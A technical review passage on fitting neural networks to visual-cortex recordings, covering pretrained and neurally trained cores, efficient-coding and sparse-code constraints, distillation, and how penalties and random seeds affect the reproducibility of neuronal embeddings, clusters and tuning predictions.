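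Some researchers also treat the readout position as a measurement of the neuron. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* separates each modelled neuron's readout position from its feature weights and examines how each relates to the connections between neurons. But training does not ensure that the position marks the centre of the receptive field. A core whose filters all sit three pixels too far left predicts equally well if every readout sits three pixels too far right, as with Klindt and colleagues' masks. This shift leaves the distances between neurons unchanged, but a shift that differs from feature to feature would distort them. The connectomics study therefore checked the readout positions against receptive-field centres in a separate series of experiments.

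## Bringing in features learned elsewhere

A core can also learn from data other than neural recordings. Millions of labelled photographs exist, while a recording session can show only a few thousand images. Researchers therefore often use transfer learning, in which they take the core from a network trained on another task, freeze it, and fit only the readouts to the recording. A milder version trains the core on the recording and the other task at the same time.

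The earlier formula for estimation error shows what they gain and lose. Let $B$ be the share of a neuron's stimulus-driven variance that even the best possible readout of the borrowed features would miss. With $N$ free weights, $P$ images and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error for orthonormal features is about

$$E \approx B + \frac{N(\sigma^2 + B)}{P}$$

The missed variance appears in both terms because it also acts as extra noise when the weights are fitted. More images shrink the second term but not the first. As an invented example, suppose a borrowed core misses 0.4 of the variance and needs 50 weights per neuron, while a core trained on the neurons misses only 0.1 but adds as much estimation error as fitting 300 weights per neuron. With a noise variance of 4, the expected FEV is as follows.

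| Images | Borrowed core | Core trained on the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| 3,400 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 20,000 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| unlimited | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The borrowed core predicts better in short recordings and worse in long ones. Only experiments can show the recording length at which this reverses for real neurons.

### Object-recognition features for V1

Cadena and colleagues made the best-known comparison, on their macaque V1 recordings. Their borrowed core, VGG-19, has 16 convolutional layers and was trained on more than a million photographs to sort them into 1,000 object categories. They fitted a separate set of readouts to each layer. FEV was 31% for the first layer, peaked at 51.6% for the fifth and then declined. The best layer depends partly on the size of the input images, because each unit covers a fixed number of pixels. When the researchers shrank or enlarged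 the images, the best layer shifted towards those with suitable receptive field sizes, but no combination of layer and image size did better than the original one.

The other network, which was trained only on the neural data, reached 49.8%. The 1.8-point difference was statistically significant across the 166 neurons, but small.

Training on only one of the five kinds of image in the stimulus set cut the data to a fifth, or about 930 images. The VGG-based model still predicted as well as it had with all the data, but the network trained on the neurons became much less accurate.

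One would expect the opposite from the parameter counts, since the VGG-based model has about 4.25 million fitted parameters and the competing model about 168,000. But almost all of the 4.25 million are readout weights, and the L1 penalty pushes most of them close to zero. The count also leaves out the frozen core, whose first five layers contain about 555,000 weights already learned from photographs.

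### Where the data run short

Cadena and colleagues concluded that the amount of data for the readout does not limit the VGG-based model, and that its remaining error comes from a mismatch between VGG's features and what V1 computes. The model's accuracy stayed level when the data shrank fivefold, as the formula predicts when the first term dominates. This holds only for a well-regularised readout. Without penalties, the same readout reached an FEV of 33% on the full dataset.

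Their second conclusion is that the other network is limited by learning the shared features, because most of its parameters are in the core. That is true for any single neuron, which has 867 readout parameters against 23,936 in the core, but the 166 readouts together have 143,922 parameters, 86% of the total. With a fifth of the data, each neuron had about 930 images for its 867 readout parameters, so the readouts may have been less accurate too. In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, the masks that locate each neuron limited accuracy even when the network had the true filter. A direct test would freeze the fully trained core and refit only the readouts on a fifth of the images. Lurz and colleagues' results for new mice, which needed only 40% of the data once the core was fixed, do suggest that learning the core accounts for much of the data the network needs.

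*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), a much broader study, seems at first to contradict the first conclusion. It fitted readouts from more than 600 pretrained networks to eight datasets, including electrode recordings from macaques and several kinds of human brain recording. More pretraining raised accuracy only up to a point. More neural data for the readout gave the largest gains, with accuracy rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. The largest macaque dataset had 22,248 images and recordings from V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. On this dataset, the readout reached a noise-corrected correlation of 0.80, and the fitted curve levelled off only above 0.9.

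The difference probably comes from the readouts. Gokce and colleagues used ridge regression, with readouts that averaged 230 million weights. Cadena and colleagues used penalties that select a few features at a few positions, which suits V1 neurons and needs far less data. Gokce and colleagues also tried a readout that shares an attention layer across subjects and has about a tenth as many weights. On the large macaque dataset it raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.85 with the same data, though ridge regression remained better on two of the six datasets. A plateau therefore shows the limit of the features only if the readout can already find the useful ones.

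### Pretrained against neurally trained cores

When neural data are plentiful, cores trained on neurons often predict responses better than cores trained on other tasks. In mouse V1, Lurz and colleagues' core predicted 33% better than one from VGG-16. In *STSBench*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for MT and MST, two areas of macaque cortex that process motion. They recorded 2,244 neurons in eight sessions while two monkeys watched 200-millisecond clips of natural video. They showed about 4,500 different clips in total and recorded each neuron's responses to about 2,200 of them on average.

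They compared small convolutional networks trained on the neurons with three kinds of ready-made core:

- a bank of hand-built motion filters
- a network trained to recognise actions in videos
- a network trained to estimate the viewer's own motion, which an earlier study had proposed as the main purpose of these areas

The networks trained on the neurons predicted their responses best, and their accuracy rose with depth up to five layers. In the action-recognition network, early layers predicted better than late ones, so the features it learned for telling actions apart were of little use for predicting these neurons.

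But the result may depend on the readout. Trepka and colleagues gave every core a factorised readout. Cadena and colleagues found that this readout lowered the FEV of their VGG-based model from 51.6% to 45.5%, below the 49.8% of the network trained on the neurons. They suspected that VGG's features, unlike those of a core trained together with its readout, had not been able to adapt to such a restricted readout. Trepka and colleagues list other readouts for pretrained networks as something still to test.

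Researchers can also fine-tune a pretrained core on neural data. Gokce and colleagues fitted the readouts first, froze them, and then trained the core on batches of neural responses alternating with batches of labelled photographs. For a small vision transformer, this raised the average noise-corrected correlation from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered object-recognition accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains generally grew with the amount of neural data, with no sign of a plateau, and mostly carried over to other datasets. Two convolutional networks hardly benefited. The photographs and the frozen readouts both keep the core close to its pretrained state, so the small gains aren't proof that the original features were nearly right.

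### Filters shared with an autoencoder

A fitted network can also learn its filters from the recording and from natural scenes together. Qiu, Klindt and colleagues did this for the mouse retina in *Efficient coding of natural scenes improves neural system identification* (2023). Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems evolved to preserve as much information about natural stimuli as possible with limited resources.

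The main dataset was small. It contained the responses of 96 cells from the ganglion cell layer of two eyes to a flickering pattern of random ultraviolet and green squares. The training part lasted 440 seconds at five frames per second, or 2,200 frames. The network had two branches.

1. The first branch predicted the cells' responses. It had 16 spatial filters of 9 × 9 pixels, temporal filters that covered eight frames, and a readout with 6,400 weights per cell. It used the Poisson loss, with an L2 penalty on the filters and an L1 penalty on the readout.
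2. The second branch was an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a hidden code and reconstructs the image from that code. Its images came from films of mouse habitats. Added noise and an L1 penalty on the code's activity limited how much information the code could carry.
3. Both branches used the same 16 spatial filters, and training adjusted them to reduce a combined loss:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{response}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

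At $w=1$ this is an ordinary fitted network. As $w$ approaches 0, only the natural scenes shape the filters. The researchers chose $w$ on validation data. Accuracy rose as $w$ fell from 1 to 0.2 and dropped sharply at lower values.

The group ran four controls because the gain might have had nothing to do with natural scenes. For example, filters that pass only coarse patterns might have done just as well.

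| Source of the constraint | What it retains of natural scenes | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| autoencoder on natural scenes | everything the autoencoder can learn | $w=0.2$ |
| autoencoder on phase-scrambled scenes | contrast at each level of detail, but no edges or shapes | $w=0.3$ |
| autoencoder on noise | nothing | $w=0.4$ |
| filters built from principal components of natural images | the patterns that vary most | 16 components |
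| filters built from smooth cosine patterns | nothing, except that coarse patterns dominate | 4 patterns |

The network with natural scenes predicted the test responses best, significantly better than the ordinary network, the principal-component filters and the phase-scrambled version. The phase-scrambled version did better than the noise version. So part of the gain came from the contrast spectrum of natural scenes, and more came from their edges and shapes.

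The autoencoder had its own L2 penalty on the shared filters, with a coefficient of about 1,000, compared with 10 in the response branch, before each branch's loss was divided by its number of images or cells. Changing $w$ therefore also changed the strength of the L2 penalty. The same was true of the noise control, and its accuracy also improved for moderate values of $w$, so some of the benefit was ordinary regularisation.

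The combined network's advantage over the ordinary one depended on how well the recordings constrained the model. It was significant when the networks trained on at least 60% of the data and largest at about 90%, and the group expects it to vanish with unlimited data. In a second recording of 427 cells, the two networks predicted equally well when they used all the data, probably because more cells constrained the shared filters. With 30% of the data, the combined network predicted better, and the 90 cells selective for the direction of motion gained more than the others. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the number of training photographs. Combining efficient coding with object-recognition training gave a better core for modelling human visual cortex than recognition training alone when both used 1,000 images, but not when they used 10,000.

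For natural movies, Qiu and colleagues found only a marginal gain in 86 cells recorded from one eye, and only when the network had less than a quarter of the data. This is probably because natural movies already contain the statistics that the autoencoder would supply. However, the cells and frame rate also differed between the two comparisons, so the stimulus may not explain the whole difference. For fitted networks in general, the result suggests that features learned from natural scenes help mainly when the experimenter has shown the animal other stimuli.

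### Scoring smooth filters for smoothness

Qiu and colleagues also report that the combined network learned more "biologically plausible" filters. They measured plausibility by fitting a two-dimensional Gaussian, a smooth round or oval bump, to each shared filter and calculating how much of the filter's variance it explained. They chose this measure because receptive fields early in the visual system are often smooth and roughly Gaussian.

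Using the filters' smoothness and compactness as evidence about the retina is largely circular, because the training favours such filters whatever the cells compute. The group used L2 penalties specifically to encourage smooth filters, and already knew from earlier work that their autoencoder learns centre-surround filters from natural images. The shared filters are also not the cells' receptive fields. Each cell combines 16 of them, and the resulting receptive fields looked much the same with and without the autoencoder.

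Two observations are less circular. First, for each of the three kinds of autoencoder input, the value of $w$ with the most Gaussian filters also gave the best predictions, which are measured against the cells' responses. But three matches are weak evidence, and the group leaves open whether one causes the other. In a later version with filters that extend over time, the principal-component filters were about as Gaussian as the autoencoder's but predicted worse. Second, the network fitted to natural movies learned filters with an average Gaussian fit of 0.96 without any autoencoder. The L2 penalty contributed here too, since it smooths filters fitted to natural stimuli.

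The Gaussian score can also penalise a correct filter because, as the group notes, some ganglion cells have irregular receptive fields with several peaks. A better test of plausibility would compare the shared filters with something the training did not favour, such as recordings from the bipolar cells that provide input to the ganglion cells.

### Sparse codes as a fixed first layer

Sparse coding is another way to derive filters from natural scenes. It learns a dictionary of patterns from which any image can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. A large dictionary contains corners, curves and crosses as well as the striped patches known as Gabor filters, the textbook description of V1 receptive fields.

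Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, learned such a dictionary from a million patches of natural images. They discarded the noisy and redundant filters and used 24 of the rest, 9 × 9 pixels each, as the frozen first layer of a small network. They fitted one network per neuron to calcium recordings from V1 of two macaques shown 9,500 black-and-white patterns such as bars, corners and crosses. The table shows the results for the 781 neurons of the first monkey.

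| First layer | Correlation with responses | Loss with half the data | Loss with an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine filters learned from the neuron | 0.448 | 8.1% | 38.6% |
| 24 Gabor filters, frozen | 0.377 | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| 24 sparse-code filters, frozen | 0.453 | 3.3% | 33.1% |

The sparse-code network did about as well as the network with nine learned filters, with half as many fitted parameters and less data. A network with four learned filters, which had the same number of fitted parameters as the sparse-code network, reached only 0.414. The network with Gabor filters lost the least when the data were shortest, but it performed well below the others with the full dataset because its features were a poor match. The gap between Gabor and sparse-code filters was largest for neurons that earlier work had classified as preferring complex patterns (0.319 against 0.408).

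Unlike Cadena and colleagues' VGG-based model, the sparse-code network lost a third of its accuracy when fitted to an eighth of the data. With its first layer frozen, the network doesn't have to learn filters, but it must still learn the weights that combine them from one neuron's responses.

The particular filters matter less than their variety. When Wu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of 24 filters, the average correlation was 0.445 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the choice of set alone could produce the difference between 0.453 and 0.448 in the table. For this reason they describe the filters as a basis that spans the neuron's components rather than as the components themselves. The stimuli also favoured the dictionary, since corners and crosses were far more common among them than in natural images. When they used natural images instead, the advantage of sparse codes over Gabor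 filters no longer distinguished the neurons with complex preferences from the others.

### Distilling a large network into a small one

Knowledge distillation transfers what a large network has learned to a compact one. *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of macaque V4 trained this way. The twin predicts wide-field calcium imaging responses from three monkeys, and each predicted unit is a patch of cortex 90 micrometres wide, not a single neuron. The developers first adapted a large general-purpose vision network to the recordings to make the teacher. They then ran the teacher on a large collection of further images and trained a small student network to reproduce its predicted responses. Finally, they adjusted the student on the real recordings.

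The second stage gives the student many more training examples than the session could, and none of them has trial noise, but they contain the teacher's errors. If the teacher is the shrunken 900-weight filter from the earlier example, with an FEV of 1/3, a linear student that copies it from a million images ends up with the same filter and the same FEV. The teacher's errors are a fixed function of the image, so they don't average out as trial noise does. A student too simple to reproduce all of these errors can discard some of them, and the final stage can correct others, but only as far as the original recordings constrain the fit.

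Bian and colleagues then used the student for in silico experiments on rendered solid objects and flat textures, and found that patches preferring outlined shapes also tend to prefer solid objects. The teacher had learned from natural photographs before it was fitted to any neurons, so that association could come from V4 or from the vision network's own features. Recording V4 responses to the same rendered objects would show which.

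### What the source task leaves out

With a frozen core, the fitted network can only combine features that were useful for the source task. If a neuron responds to something else, a longer recording makes the fit more precise but does not remove the error, which can be large. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* measured how well networks predict mouse neurons as a share of how consistent the responses are between animals. VGG-16, a deep network trained to recognise objects in high-resolution images, reached 56% of this ceiling, while shallower networks that learned from low-resolution images without labels reached 90%. The networks differ in depth, resolution and training task, so the result does not show which of these mattered most, but all three are properties of the source network, not the recording.

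*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared cores from 23 networks, each trained on a different vision task. The choice of task made a large difference for V4 and a smaller one for V1. Features learned for classifying what an image shows predicted V4 responses best, but other tasks explained aspects of those responses that no single classification task captured.

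A constraint based on natural scenes can be unsuitable for a neuron in the same way. Qiu and colleagues cite a type of mouse ganglion cell that responds best to a small dark moving spot, perhaps because it detects birds of prey. They expect models of such cells to gain little from a network that learned to represent whole scenes efficiently.

It is also risky to infer the purpose of V1 from how well a network's features predict its neurons. Cadena and colleagues took the success of VGG's features in V1 as support for explaining early vision by high-level goals such as object recognition. But the choice of task has little effect on predictions for V1, and Gokce and colleagues found that networks of many designs converge on similar accuracy after enough pretraining. Features that any network learns from natural images could predict V1 neurons well even if V1 has nothing to do with recognising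 objects.

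## Different networks from the same data

A core trained on the neurons comes out differently each time, whereas everyone who downloads VGG-19 gets the same features. Training begins from random weights set by a number called the seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with different filters and readouts, often with nearly equal accuracy. Part of the difference is trivial, because the second run may learn the same features in another order, or features twice as large with readout weights half the size. Other differences remain after correcting for these, and they matter when researchers interpret the weights. Several groups treat each neuron's vector of readout feature weights, called a neuronal embedding, as a summary of what the neuron computes, and search for groups of similar embeddings to find types of neuron.

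### One function, several embeddings

Suppose a core has three feature maps. Two are exact copies of a feature A, and the third is an unrelated feature B. A neuron that responds exactly as A does can be fitted with any weights on the two copies that add up to 1. The copies always have the same value, so gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between the two weights stays at its starting value.

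| Neuron | What it computes | Starting weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | (0.5, −0.3, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) |
| Y | A | (−0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) |
| Z | 0.7 A + 0.7 B | (0.3, −0.3, 0) | (0.65, 0.05, 0.7) |

X and Y compute the same function, but their embeddings are 1.13 apart. The embeddings of X and Z are only 0.74 apart, although their responses have a correlation of 0.71 if A and B vary equally. A clustering algorithm would group X with Z rather than with Y.

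As with the two features that always occur together, a weak L1 penalty does not determine how weight is split between identical copies of a feature, while L2 splits it evenly, so X and Y both end up at (0.5, 0.5, 0). But the distances between neurons then depend on how many copies of each feature the core happened to learn. If it learned A four times, L2 gives each copy a quarter of the weight, and two neurons whose use of A differs by 1 are only 0.5 apart. If it learned A once, they are 1 apart. The embeddings can therefore differ mainly in A with one seed and mainly in B with another.

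Real cores probably contain many such near-copies. Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues argue in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex* that the core has more features than it needs, so many readout vectors represent nearly the same function. They tested how much this matters on the SENSORIUM recordings from seven mice.

### Measuring whether clusters repeat

Their core was rotation-equivariant, with 16 features at eight orientations each, so every embedding had 128 numbers. They trained three networks from different seeds for each design. Some networks had the factorised readout and others had the Gaussian readout.

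Two neurons can compute the same thing at different orientations, so before clustering, the group shifted each embedding cyclically through the eight orientations to align the embeddings as closely as possible. They then sorted 14,000 neurons, 2,000 from each mouse, with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The number of types is unknown, so they tried between 5 and 100 clusters.

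The cluster labels of two runs cannot be compared directly, since cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 17 in the other. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids labels by counting pairs of neurons. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, $a$ and $b$ the numbers of pairs that share a cluster in the first and second run, and $T$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - ab/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - ab/T}$$

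The term $ab/T$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

If one run divides six neurons into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, only neuron 3 has changed cluster. Of the 15 pairs of neurons, 6 share a cluster in the first run, 7 in the second and 4 in both. By chance, 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs would be expected to share a cluster in both runs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, where 6.5 is the mean of 6 and 7. In a large population with 20 equal clusters, an ARI of 0.3 means that two neurons grouped together in one run have about a one-in-three chance of being together in the next.

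### Penalties that create clumps

Earlier studies with factorised readouts found clumps in the embeddings and suggested that these were functional cell types. The newer Gaussian readout predicts considerably better, but its clumps were much less clear, and its clusters were less consistent across seeds regardless of the number of clusters. The factorised readout needs a strong L1 penalty to work, while the Gaussian readout does not, so the group suspected that the penalty caused the clumps.

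Adding a strong L1 penalty to the Gaussian readout, the same for every neuron, made the embeddings sparse. Clear clumps appeared in t-SNE plots, which map high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping neighbours close. Prediction fell to about the level of the factorised readout. But the clusters were no more consistent across seeds than before. Sparse embeddings tend to clump according to which features keep non-zero weights, and these can differ from run to run when several features are interchangeable.

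Turishcheva, Dobrev and colleagues (2024), in *The landscape of functional neuron embeddings depends on regularization*, found that the strength of the readout penalty affected the clumps more than the type of readout did. The penalty had the same effect in networks fitted to video from ten mice, and again reduced accuracy. Smoothness and group sparsity penalties on the core changed neither the clumps nor the accuracy.

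The factorised readout's clusters were more consistent, however, so sparsity alone could not explain its advantage. Its penalty applies to the mask and the feature weights together, which means that the pressure on the feature weights depends on the size of the neuron's mask and so differs between neurons. Turishcheva and colleagues imitated this in the Gaussian readout with a separate factor $\beta_n$ for each neuron:

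$$\gamma \sum_n \beta_n \lVert w_n\rVert_1$$

Training adjusts the factors, and a further term constrains them to stay close to 1. If the constraint is loose, training lowers nearly all the factors, which avoids the penalty, whereas a tight constraint makes it redistribute the penalty among the neurons. The best version with a tight constraint predicted about as well as the unpenalised Gaussian readout, and its clusters were more consistent than those of the factorised readout or of any uniform penalty. The group suspects that noisy neurons now receive enough regularisation. This fits the Gaussian derivation, in which noisier neurons need a stronger penalty.

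The group also removed redundant features directly. They masked each of the core's 16 features in turn, deleted the one whose masking reduced prediction accuracy least, retrained briefly, and repeated. Accuracy rose slightly at first, and between a third and a half of the features could be removed without losing accuracy. The unpenalised network kept 7 of its 16 features, while networks with strong L1 needed 11 or 12, probably because the penalty had already limited how many features they learned.

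Pruning made the clusters more consistent, but only in networks that also had an L1 penalty. Exact copies of features therefore explain only part of the inconsistency. The features that remain after pruning can still be correlated, and without a penalty, trial noise and the starting weights determine how a neuron's weight is divided among them. Pruning the network with adaptive penalties brought no further improvement.

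None of these methods made the clusters reliable. With 20 clusters, the ARI ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.3 across the designs. The designs ranked in the same order on other measures of agreement, and a core without built-in rotations gave a similar pattern.

### Do the predictions agree?

Most users of digital twins never look at the weights. They present stimuli to the network and record its predicted responses, and it seems reasonable to expect that these will agree even when the weights do not. Turishcheva and colleagues make this argument too, noting that experiments in animals have repeatedly confirmed predicted responses but have not validated embeddings. They tested the agreement in two ways. First, they correlated the responses that different runs predicted for the same neuron. Second, they presented gratings and measured four familiar properties of V1 neurons in every run:

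- orientation tuning, the effect of rotating the grating
- phase tuning, the effect of shifting its stripes
- surround suppression, the drop in response when the grating extends beyond the receptive field
- cross-orientation inhibition, the drop when a second grating at right angles overlaps the first

The group calculated an index for each of the first two properties by fitting a sine wave to the responses and dividing its amplitude by its mean. For the other two, the index is the largest fractional drop in response. The table gives the error between runs relative to how much the index varies among neurons. An error of 0 would mean that a neuron's index was the same in all runs, while an error of 1 means that two runs differ about as much for the same neuron as neurons typically differ from the average.

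| Network | Correlation of predictions | Orientation error | Phase error | Surround error | Cross-orientation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factorised readout | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian, no penalty, pruned | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian, strong uniform L1 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Gaussian, adaptive L1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

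Predictions agree better between runs than clusters do, though correlation and ARI are not on the same scale. At a correlation of 0.81, one run's predictions account for only about two-thirds of the variance in another's. The average includes noisy neurons, which the data constrain least, so predictions for well-recorded neurons probably agree better.

The results are worse on the gratings, a harder test because the network had never seen them in training. In strongly penalised networks, a neuron's tuning varied as much between runs as tuning varies between neurons. A design that improves one kind of reproducibility can worsen another. Strong L1 raised the agreement of the predictions from 0.76 to 0.86 but also raised the orientation error from 0.69 to 1.03. The adaptive penalty gave the most consistent clusters but less consistent tuning than the factorised readout.

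Part of the disagreement comes from how the indices were measured. The researchers first used the network to find each neuron's best grating patch and then varied that patch, so two runs that found different patches gave different indices. The best patches tended to be smaller in heavily penalised networks.

### Responses pulled towards the mean

Strong uniform penalties also changed the tuning. The predicted responses moved towards each neuron's mean, so the tuning curves flattened and their baselines rose. Suppose a neuron's response varies between 2 and 18 spikes per second as a grating rotates, around a mean of 10. Its orientation index is 8/10 = 0.8. If the network shrinks every response halfway to the mean, the curve runs from 6 to 14 and the index falls to 0.4, so the neuron looks weakly tuned. Surround suppression, cross-orientation inhibition and phase sensitivity also appear weaker.

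Such shrinkage would lower FEV from 1 to 0.75 but leave the correlation between predicted and true responses unchanged. Turishcheva and colleagues, like many others, measured accuracy by correlation. A study that selects its penalty by correlation and then reports tuning indices could underestimate the tuning of a whole population, and the error would not show in its scores. The unpenalised Gaussian networks predicted the largest swings in response, and the factorised and adaptive ones were in between. Nobody can tell which predictions are right without recorded responses to the same gratings.

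### Cell types or a continuum

The retina has well-established types of ganglion cell. It is not known whether the excitatory neurons of mouse V1 also form types, and estimates of the number of types range from 20 to 50. An ARI of 0.3 is too low to support a list of types, since most pairs of neurons grouped together in one run would be separated in another. It doesn't rule out types either. The networks may fail to recover clusters that exist, or the neurons may vary continuously, in which case any boundary between types is arbitrary.

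If neurons form a continuum, the ARI would be low even with perfect embeddings. Neurons might, for example, vary smoothly in three properties that wrap around, as orientation does, and each run might cut this space into 27 equal blocks with randomly placed boundaries. Two neurons that share a block in one run would then share one in the next with probability $(2/3)^3$, about 0.30, and the ARI would average 0.27. K-means also adds some inconsistency. When Turishcheva and colleagues clustered the embeddings of a single network several times, changing only the starting centres, the ARI could still be very low.

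Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, tried to separate the two explanations with DECEMber, a four-step method that builds the assumption of types into training. If types exist, a network trained to find them should find the same ones every time.

1. Train an ordinary fitted network for a few passes through the data.
2. Run k-means on the embeddings to obtain starting clusters, each with a centre and its own spread along every dimension.
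3. For each neuron, compute the probability of belonging to each cluster, then sharpen these probabilities by squaring and rescaling them. With two equally large clusters, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.
4. Continue training with an added loss that penalises the gap between the original and the sharpened probabilities, and update the clusters after every batch.

The added loss pulls each neuron towards the cluster it already resembles most. The cluster spreads are essential. In a test with 2,500 simulated linear neurons of two types, DECEMber recovered both types. An earlier version of the method, which gave all clusters the same fixed spread, moved both cluster centres to the same point.

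Marmoset retinal ganglion cells, whose types are known, provided a check on real neurons. The first retina had 145 labelled cells in four types, one with only five members. The clusters matched the labels almost perfectly, with an ARI of 0.96 across three seeds, and the network predicted responses with a correlation of 0.81. In mouse V1, with 5 to 60 clusters, the method doubled the baseline's ARI without losing accuracy. Strengthening the clustering loss further made the clusters look cleaner in the plots, but prediction got worse and the ARI stopped rising.

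Nellen and colleagues expected the ARI to peak at the true number of types if there was one. They found no peak under any setting and concluded that excitatory neurons in mouse V1 probably form a continuum with some local structure. Studies of these neurons' shapes and electrical properties had also found no clear boundaries. The retinal check makes the negative result more informative because it shows that the method can find types. But the retina was an easier problem, with few types, two of which accounted for most of the cells. Types in V1 could be too numerous, too unequal in size or too noisy for the ARI to show a peak. The doubling in V1 also needs careful interpretation, because the loss favours compact clusters whether or not the neurons form any. If the loss sharpened gradual differences that all the runs had picked up, agreement between runs would be expected to rise.

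### Equal scores from different architectures

The choice of core, like the seed, the penalty and the readout, determines what a network learns from a recording. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* compares eight designs for the part that processes each video frame, from a small convolutional network to standard image-recognition networks. Each design was trained from three seeds on the same recordings of V1 in three freely moving mice, with the same loss and the same kind of layer for combining frames over time.

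They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the internal features. One classifier was trained to identify which of eight orientations a grating had, with a chance accuracy of 0.125. Two others were trained to detect a faint target and to judge the direction of moving dots.

| Design | Correlation with neural responses | Orientation accuracy | Contrast detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
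| small convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 |

The two designs predict the neurons almost equally well and detect contrast equally well, but orientation is much easier to read out of the first than out of SqueezeNet. The gap of 0.16 is larger than the variation across seeds (standard deviation 0.02 for the first design and 0.09 for SqueezeNet). Anyone who examined the core to learn how V1 represents orientation would reach a different conclusion depending on the design, and the prediction scores are too close to show which design to use.

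Across all eight designs, better prediction still correlated with better decoding, at 0.79 for orientation, 0.88 for contrast and 0.69 for motion. The motion correlation was not quite significant with only eight designs. Prediction accuracy therefore narrows down the plausible networks, but not to a single one.

The comparison varied the architecture and does not show what the penalty contributes. It also tested the networks' internal features rather than the predicted neural responses. SqueezeNet's features may encode orientation in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, and the two networks could still predict similar responses to gratings.

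### When a sparse fit can recover the circuit

Some researchers want more than a reproducible summary. They want each unit of the network to correspond to a cell and each weight to a synapse. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, worked out when this is possible. They analysed a network with one layer of hidden units and a direct path from input to output, called a skip connection:

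$$f(x) = W_2\max(0,\; W_1x + b_1) + W_3x + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden units, $W_2$ the weights out of them, $W_3$ the direct weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. A hidden unit is silent until its input passes a threshold. The output therefore has a kink wherever a unit switches on, and the position of the kink reveals the unit's input weights and threshold. The theorem says that enough measurements of input and output determine the whole network, apart from the order of the hidden units and a scale factor for each, under three conditions:

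- every hidden unit has a connection to both the input and the output
- no two hidden units have proportional input weights
- all the weights into the hidden units are positive or zero

The third condition is needed because $\max(0,z) = z + \max(0,-z)$. Replacing a hidden unit that responds to increases in light with one that responds to decreases leaves the output unchanged if the direct path changes to compensate. Recordings of the output cannot distinguish the two circuits, but knowing that the synapses are excitatory excludes one of them.

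The theorem assumes unlimited data, so Bagherian and colleagues also simulated four small circuits modelled on the retina, with 36 or 96 synapses, and fitted larger networks to their responses with an L1 penalty. They scored the match between fitted and true weights on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the sign of every weight fixed and about 500 free weights, the score reached at least 0.9 for all four circuits. When the signs were not fixed, the fits failed to recover the true weights. Without the L1 penalty, the fits still recovered the circuit that had no skip connection, but not a circuit that had one. The type of image also mattered when data were scarce. Reaching a score of 0.9 took about 400 random checkerboards or 630 photographs.

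The group then fitted a network with 417 free weights to real ganglion cells from the mouse retina, using 4,500 to 7,000 two-second clips of white noise. They fitted 14 cells of one type from 5 to 10 starting points per cell. Every fit contained the arrangement that earlier experiments had found, with excitation from one pathway and inhibition from the opposite one. Every fit also contained an extra excitatory input, which the researchers propose as a hypothesis to test. Fits to three other cell types had the same arrangement with different weights. The cells may be wired this way, or the network may tend towards this solution whenever its assumptions are slightly wrong. In simulations, the method had always identified the correct circuit out of four candidates, but the network could represent the true circuit in every case.

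A typical network fitted to visual cortex meets few of these conditions. Its core has far more weights, which may take either sign, and its features do not correspond to known cells. An L1 penalty on the readout makes the readout weights sparse, but nothing in this theory suggests that sparse weights correspond to connections.

### Ensembles and uncertainty

When several networks fit the data, researchers often average the predictions of an ensemble, a set of networks trained with different seeds. This removes much of the variation specific to each run. If predictions from two runs have a correlation of 0.76, as for the unpenalised Gaussian readout, about 24% of their variance is specific to the run. Averaging five runs divides that variance by five, so two separate five-run averages would have a correlation of about 0.94.

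The spread within the ensemble also indicates which conclusions depend on the seed, but it leaves out two sources of error. All the runs learn from the same recording, so they may fit the same trial noise in the same way. They also share the same penalty and any bias it introduces. In the duplicated-map example, every run with an L2 penalty gives the two copies equal weight, and the runs would agree just as closely if the maps were only near-copies and the neuron used one of them. Capturing the first error requires refitting on different parts of the recording, and capturing the second requires varying the penalty as well.

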